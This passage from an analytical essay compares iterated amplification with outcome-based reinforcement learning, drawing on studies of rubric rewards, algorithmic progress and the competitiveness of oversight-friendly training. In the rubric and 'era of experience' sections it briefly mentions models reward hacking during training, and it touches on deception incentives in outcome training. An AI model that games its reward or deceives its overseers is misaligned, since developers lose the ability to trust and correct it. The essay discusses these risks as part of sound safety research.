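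Whether amplification relies on "the same kind of structure" depends on whether the human-designed split remains after training. In Tree of Thoughts, the person's design stays in place and limits every answer, whereas in amplification the split disappears. Amplification's proponents insist on removing it because they think solving the parts of an interesting problem separately is often much less efficient than considering the whole. The split only has to help a little during training. If ten copies of the model working together do 10% better than one copy, their answers are still worth learning from, and the next round can start from a better model.

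That is a much weaker requirement than having the best way to solve the problem, but it isn't always met. In Zhang, Kraska and Khattab's tests, delegation made GPT-5.2 much worse at mathematics, and training on those answers would have made the model worse. When humans gave hints about how to split the problems, delegation improved its results instead. This is some of the best available evidence for Christiano and colleagues' central assumption, that a person can coordinate copies of a model so that they do better than one copy, but it covers only a few kinds of problem and involved no training.

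The closest thing to a large trial came before the reasoning models. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI researchers including Christiano trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise short passages, then to summarise the summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. People gave feedback on the pieces without having to read the book. The resulting summaries were sensible, and matched the quality of human-written ones for about 5% of the books. A program cut the text into chunks, so the trial tested human feedback on small parts more than human skill at choosing those parts.

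The ceiling that Silver and Sutton describe is also higher for amplification than for ordinary human ratings. A rater who judges a whole answer can't reward what they don't understand. In amplification, the person judges only how a few subanswers bear on one question, and copies of X do the rest. If everything works, X approximates what an enormous team of copies of the person could produce, which could go well beyond any single expert's work. The team might still miss an idea that doesn't break into parts any member would think to ask about, and a system that learns from experience would have an advantage there.

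### Sampling, selecting and retraining

Reasoning models still use the loop at the centre of amplification. A slow procedure built around the model produces better answers than the model can give directly, the model learns to imitate them, and the improved model improves the procedure in turn. Several of the methods described earlier follow the same pattern. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as very similar to Expert Iteration, the approach behind AlphaZero.

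| Method | How it improves on the model's direct answer | What decides which answers are good |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Search over possible moves | The result of the game |
| STaR | Repeated attempts, with a hint after a failure | The known answer |
| DeepSeek-R1's third stage | Several solutions per problem | Mainly answer checks, plus filters for readability |
| DeepSearch | A tree search over reasoning steps | An answer checker |
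| Iterated amplification | Copies of the model answer subquestions | The way a person combines the answers |

The gain from sampling can be large. A model that solves a problem a quarter of the time has a 99% chance of producing at least one right answer in 16 independent attempts. If a checker picks out that answer, the model can train on it. So the general idea of amplifying a model and then distilling the result has done well. The important difference, shown in the last column of the table, is that amplification has no outside judge.

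The success of these loops therefore cannot show that amplification would work, but it removes one reason to think it could not, since training a model on the output of a more elaborate version of itself is common practice. A weak judge can still stall the loop, as the value model did in DeepSeek's attempt at MCTS. In amplification, bad judgments by the person, or by the model that imitates the person, could do the same, and there would be no final answer to reveal the problem.

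Outcome training has also involved human structure. People edited R1's first training examples and chose how it should sound. If the pessimists in the pass@k dispute are right, outcome training mostly makes a model better at using strategies that people had already written down. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) quotes Sutton himself as saying in 2025 that language models use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". Rogers argues that a model has to depend on human knowledge when that knowledge is a large part of what it must represent. Chess is different because a program can generate as many games as it needs.

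### More progress from algorithms than from computation

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the company clarified that this total includes reinforcement learning. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

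Rogers distinguishes a hard reading of the bitter lesson, that scale is all anyone needs, from a soft one, that methods relying on computation have historically beaten those relying on human knowledge. Kaplan's statement counts against the hard reading. If better algorithms accounted for most of the progress, human ingenuity mattered a great deal, and nobody could have got the same results by running the methods of 2022 on bigger computers.

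The soft reading survives because Sutton warns against building in what people know about a particular subject, not against algorithms in general. Search and learning are themselves algorithms, and the algorithmic progress in question seems to be mostly general. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 149, against 137 for GPT-4.5, which had done better in pre-training. Kaplan uses these figures to show how much reinforcement learning can add. The companies measure pre-training on different data and the index scores come from different set-ups, so the exact gaps mean little.

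The effects of algorithms and computation are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many innovations help little or even hurt in small training runs, but help more as runs grow. One example is the Transformer, the design behind current language models, whose advantage over the older LSTM networks increases with scale, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. So a general method may win because computation is plentiful, and researchers measuring the sources of progress may then credit the algorithm.

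Someone who had judged outcome training by DeepSeek's early runs with small models would have dropped it. Amplification's toy experiments and the many small studies of PRMs could be equally misleading, making those methods look either better or worse than they would at larger scale. This makes it hard for either side of the argument about amplification to rely on them.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using each year's published recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times more efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better models. Choosing and filtering text involves a lot of human judgment about what is worth learning. Their runs were tiny by current standards and covered only pre-training, but they suggest that "algorithmic progress" can include a good deal of human knowledge that came in through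 the data.

### Tasks that no answer checker covers

Every example in Sutton's essay can be scored. A game of chess has a winner, a transcript either matches the recording or does not, and a picture has a label. The mathematics and programming problems on which reasoning models pulled ahead can be scored too. Christiano and colleagues had said in 2018 that such tasks don't need human decomposition. They would have predicted outcome training's success on these tasks, so it can hardly refute their view.

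Evidence that outcome training also wins where no checker exists would count against them. Brown says in the Latent Space interview that it does, and cites Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes long reports. He argues that success at this task has no easily verifiable measure, yet the product does extremely well, and he calls this an existence proof.

The point is reasonable, since skills learned on checkable problems evidently carry over to some others. But the popularity of a report-writing tool shows only that users like the reports, which may still be wrong about things the users couldn't have checked themselves. Amplification is meant for those cases. OpenAI may also have used human judgments or checkable questions to train the product.

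Silver and Sutton propose to widen the range of outcomes that can serve as rewards. A health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. Users would still influence the reward function, which would combine these measurements according to their goals and adjust to their feedback. This would make outcome training possible for many tasks, but it helps less with a transit system whose effects take a decade to appear, or with a 30-year forecast.

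An easy measurement can also be the wrong target. *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, objects that the proposal leaves the central safety problem open. The discussion includes a warning that developers may be able to patch reward hacking in nearly all the situations a system normally meets, but that the patches may fail in extreme ones.

Brown also cautions against generalising from Go. Self-play brings a program steadily closer to a strategy that no opponent can expect to beat, but only in two-player games where one player wins what the other loses. In other settings, he says, it can lead to very strange behaviour. AlphaZero's rise above human play is therefore weak evidence about policy advice.

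### Rubrics, or splitting the evaluation

Since 2025, developers have increasingly used rubrics to train models on open-ended tasks. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular question. A language model checks the answer against each one, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if not, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. Suppose someone describes chest pain, and the rubric gives 5 points for advising emergency care, 2 for asking how long the pain has lasted and 1 for avoiding jargon. An answer that meets all but the second criterion earns 6/8, or 0.75.

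This puts human structure back into training, but people, or models working from people's examples, now break down the evaluation of a solution instead of the solution itself. Stuhlmüller and Byun suggested something similar in 2022 for judging search results, which was to break the question "Is this result trustworthy?" into narrower ones, such as whether the author is an expert in the field.

OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), a test of medical conversations, shows the scale of the human work. For its 5,000 conversations, 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria. The reasoning model o3 scored 60% and GPT-4o 32%, so the advantage of reasoning models extends beyond questions with a single right answer. But OpenAI has not said what rewards it used for o3, so the result can't be credited to outcome training alone.

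*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with GRPO. Language models wrote the criteria, mostly with a reference answer to work from. On HealthBench, the best version scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than a model rewarded with a judge's single overall rating. Criteria written without a reference answer worked less well, which suggests that the expert knowledge in the references mattered.

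*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025) describes a larger effort, with more than 10,000 rubrics from people and models. Training on about 5,000 examples raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on open-ended tests by 5.2 percentage points. Early runs produced reward hacking, so the researchers added a rubric that penalised it.

These results are modest, and they come from comparisons with other learned judges because there was no answer checker. Still, they show that structure written by people can improve a model through reinforcement learning, which the argument against amplification gives reason to doubt. It may not work on questions beyond human ability, which these results don't address. A physician can list what a good reply about chest pain should contain, but people can't write a reliable list for a research plan they don't understand unless they get help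 with the parts, which amplification is supposed to provide.

### Competing where outcomes can be checked

Defenders of human-structured training can also reply that the structure's main purpose was always to let people see what a system is doing and correct it, rather than to raise scores. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* makes this purpose explicit by combining amplification with oversight, in which the amplified system inspects the model as it changes during training.

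That reply is not enough, because one model usually does both kinds of work. A company that sells a general-purpose assistant needs it to write code and solve equations as well as give advice. Few developers would give up a gain as large as R1's over DeepSeek-V3 for a training scheme that was easier to oversee, and those who did would lose users to competitors.

The obvious compromise is to train on outcomes where a checker exists and use human structure elsewhere. R1's training was already roughly such a mixture. But this gives up part of what Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted. A model that has learned from outcomes to solve hard problems in its own way may reason the same way on questions where people were relying on a process they had approved. Uesato and colleagues found low trace error after training on human solutions, which suggests that good reasoning habits can survive some outcome training.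 However, their runs were far shorter than R1-Zero's, and grade-school mathematics provides little incentive for deception.

The disadvantage a developer could tolerate depends partly on how fast the field moves. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the training computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If amplification doubled the computation needed for training, as it roughly did in the toy experiments, it would put a developer four to five months behind an otherwise equal rival. A company with a comfortable lead might accept that. But real tasks could require much more additional computation, and if the method stopped improving at some level, no amount of extra computation would close the gap.

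Rules that bind every developer would affect how well human-structured training can compete. Stuhlmüller and Byun thought that future laws might favour systems whose workings people can follow. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits on their models and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached agreed milestones. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but, according to Radar Digital, warned that a limit on pre-training alone could push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. Such a limit would increase the pressure to train on outcomes and make it even harder for a slower, human-structured scheme to compete.
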